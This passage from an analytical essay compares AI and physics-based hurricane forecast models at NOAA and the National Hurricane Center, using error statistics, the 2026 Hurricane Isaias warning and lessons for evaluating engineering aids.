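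- AIGFS is the AI counterpart of NOAA's global physics model, the GFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, call it an emulator of the GFS, which they built by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. It has smaller track errors at longer lead times and uses up to 99.7% less computing, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).
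- AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts. It is about as skilful as the physics ensemble and needs only 9% of the computing, as WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports.
- HGEFS combines the AI and physics ensembles, which NOAA says gives a better picture of how uncertain a forecast is.

When NOAA launched AIGFS, it acknowledged that the first version predicted cyclone intensity less accurately than the GFS. Forecasters have other sources for intensity.

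Both organisations have kept their physics models, and their physics ensembles were still running in October 2026. Promoting AI output in forecasting is therefore safer than granting maintenance credit, because it adds a source without removing a check. Hogsett argues for keeping both AI and physics models because they make different kinds of error. They probably do, but the errors can't be fully independent when the AI has learned from reanalysis, and an emulator of the GFS may well share some of its faults.

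### DeepMind's model at the National Hurricane Center

The NHC worked with DeepMind on the cyclone model, and 2025 was the first season in which its forecasters used AI-based weather models in real time. Cangialosi and colleagues report these average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles. "Blend" is HCCA, a weighted combination of models that corrects for their past biases.

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
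|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| Blend (HCCA) | 31 | 53 | 87 | 118 | 162 |
| ECMWF physics model | 38 | 65 | 103 | 126 | 175 |
| GFS physics model | 46 | 79 | 129 | 221 | 362 |
| Simple baseline | 89 | 191 | 294 | 377 | 429 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead over the official forecast as slight, but the lead was 18% at three days, which seems larger than that. It had disappeared by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the lead was largest at long range. At four days, DeepMind's average error was 57 miles, compared with 78 for the official forecast.

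Compared with the official forecast, DeepMind did less well on intensity than on track. Their intensity errors were nearly equal in the Atlantic, but the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific (at three days, for example, its error was 10.5 knots and DeepMind's was 12.9). Across both oceans and all eight lead times, DeepMind had the smaller track error in 13 of 16 comparisons. The official forecast had the smaller intensity error in 12 and tied in one.

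Hogsett had encouraged people to focus on the official forecast because, he said, it was the most skilful and surpassed any individual model. The NHC's own figures show that this was not true of tracks in 2025. Forecasters could not have known in June that a model without a track record would beat the official forecast. They were also using DeepMind's output to make that forecast, so the two were not independent, and the official errors might have been larger without it.

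Some of the people who measured the forecast errors had also worked with Google. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the model, as did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief whose preliminary figures for 2026 have been widely quoted. This overlap is less worrying because the forecasts and storm tracks are public, so outsiders can recalculate the errors.

DeepMind cites Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, as its model's main practical success. NOAA slides show that the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles four days before landfall. DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones, or slightly better, and much more accurate than any other individual model's. Hogsett agreed that the AI models had identified the likely track and intensity very early, but said the traditional models did better in other cases.

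By 2026, forecasters were using the model routinely. In August, for example, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 9* (2026) placed the official track between the DeepMind average and the HCCA blend. Franklin's figures up to 6 September, which Local 10 published, show that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones, with errors as much as 30% lower at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

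### Why forecasters don't just copy the best model

If DeepMind's tracks are better, forecasters who depart from them will usually make the official track worse. They still do so partly for consistency. A model's forecast can swing west and then back east within 12 hours, and a county can't start an evacuation, cancel it and start again. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy so that its forecast changes gradually.

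Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, is an example of this trade-off. DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average track error, but they jumped around from one to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Forecasters also have trouble judging the model's output because it comes without an explanation. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", since they like to know why an answer is right. They decided to use the model because of its results.

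### What the AI forecasts changed for Hurricane Isaias

In early October 2026, Tropical Storm Isaias was strengthening in the southern Gulf of Mexico. The physics models tended to predict a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore around Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models tended to predict a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

On the morning of 7 October, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) moved its official forecast track east, though not as far as DeepMind's. Its *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) announced a hurricane watch from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the NHC said it issued the watches because of the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side.

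Forecasters normally issue a hurricane watch about 48 hours before the first tropical-storm-force winds. The physics ensembles predicted that the storm would arrive at least 24 hours later than it did. If forecasters had relied on those ensembles, they could have issued the watch about a day later and might have centred it too far west. Nobody can know what they would have done without the AI models, but this is the clearest sign that those models changed the warning as well as the forecast track.

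In the early hours of 8 October, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) explained that the official track continued to rely on DeepMind and HCCA because they had been the best track guidance that year. The forecaster, Philippe Papin, attributed the coming turn north to a ridge of high pressure near the Bahamas and a trough over Texas. He also used experimental radar data to support the official estimate of the storm's current wind speed, 70 knots, so DeepMind's model is not the only experimental product that can affect an official number.

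Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October, about 40 hours after that discussion. Interpolating between the official forecast positions puts the storm about 60 nautical miles west of Destin at that time, so the official forecast would have been more accurate if it had given DeepMind's forecast even more weight. The error mattered less because Destin was well inside the hurricane warning, which ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the far side of Bay County, Florida. The official forecast of 105-mile-an-hour winds for that afternoon matched the storm's winds at landfall. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the official forecast had beaten DeepMind's on intensity.

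*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary comparison of the ensembles by HurriLab, a weather technology company. HurriLab used a version of the energy score, which is roughly the average distance from the forecasts to the real storm, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. Suppose every forecast is 100 miles from the storm. If they all agree on the same wrong place, the score is 100. If they are scattered around the storm and are 120 miles apart on average, the score is 100 − 60 = 40. Lower scores are better, so an ensemble is penalised more when its forecasts agree on the wrong place.

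DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and then NOAA's. The physics ensembles came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the adoption of AI models at the NHC before starting the company in June, so he is not a neutral judge. The gap is large enough that his background probably doesn't matter, but the comparison covers only one storm.

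### Influence without authority

DeepMind's model influenced the Isaias warning but had no authority over it. The NHC would have been responsible if the watch had covered the wrong coast. The NHC can issue warnings but cannot order evacuations. In its bulletins, it told residents to evacuate if local officials told them to, so a hurricane warning is itself an advisory output for a county official deciding whether to order an evacuation.

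The scores can show whether forecasters' judgement improves the forecast, which is hard to establish about most human reviewers' judgement. In 2025 the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's model on intensity and usually less accurate on track. If that pattern holds, it would make sense for forecasters to follow the model more closely on track and concentrate on intensity, consistency and explaining the hazards. The pattern would be a poor reason to let the model issue warnings, since a warning also depends on storm surge, rainfall and how much time people need to leave.

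Relying on one company's model is also risky, because the company could change or withdraw it. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can get updates within weeks, while physics models get them once a year at best. DeepMind released the code and weights of its 2025 cyclone model in August 2026, so weather agencies could keep running that version themselves.

### What engineers can borrow

The NHC issued 538 official forecasts in 2025 across its two oceans and could check each within days. Traffic planning produces outcomes just as quickly, so the FAA could score SMART every day against the older systems and a simple baseline such as "the same as last week". Engineers who store their sensor data can also run a new version of a model on old cases. DeepMind did this with storms from 2023 and 2024, and its model's average five-day track error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics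 ensemble, according to EconoTimes.

The Atlantic comparison at five days covers 59 forecasts, but that number overstates the evidence. The forecasts come from at most 11 named storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm will usually be wrong in the same way. Counting every vibration reading from one gearbox as a separate test would overstate the evidence for the same reason, and to a greater degree.

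Gearbox warnings are harder to score than weather forecasts. Responding to a hurricane forecast doesn't affect the hurricane, but replacing a suspect gear removes the chance to see whether it would have failed. Only a workshop report on the gear can settle that question, and GE Aviation couldn't get such reports for its helicopter trials. Weather agencies exchange observations across borders, while airlines and manufacturers usually keep their data private, so outsiders can't check a developer's claims. Catastrophic gear failures are also so rare that even a shared archive might hold only a handful.

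Forecasters also learn from every storm because they measure how many miles they were off instead of just counting hits and misses. Developers of some engineering aids could do the same. Those working on the Munich landing aid, for example, learn most about its misses from the few approaches that become unstable. If the aid also predicted the airspeed at 1,000 feet, they could compare the prediction with the actual airspeed on every landing.
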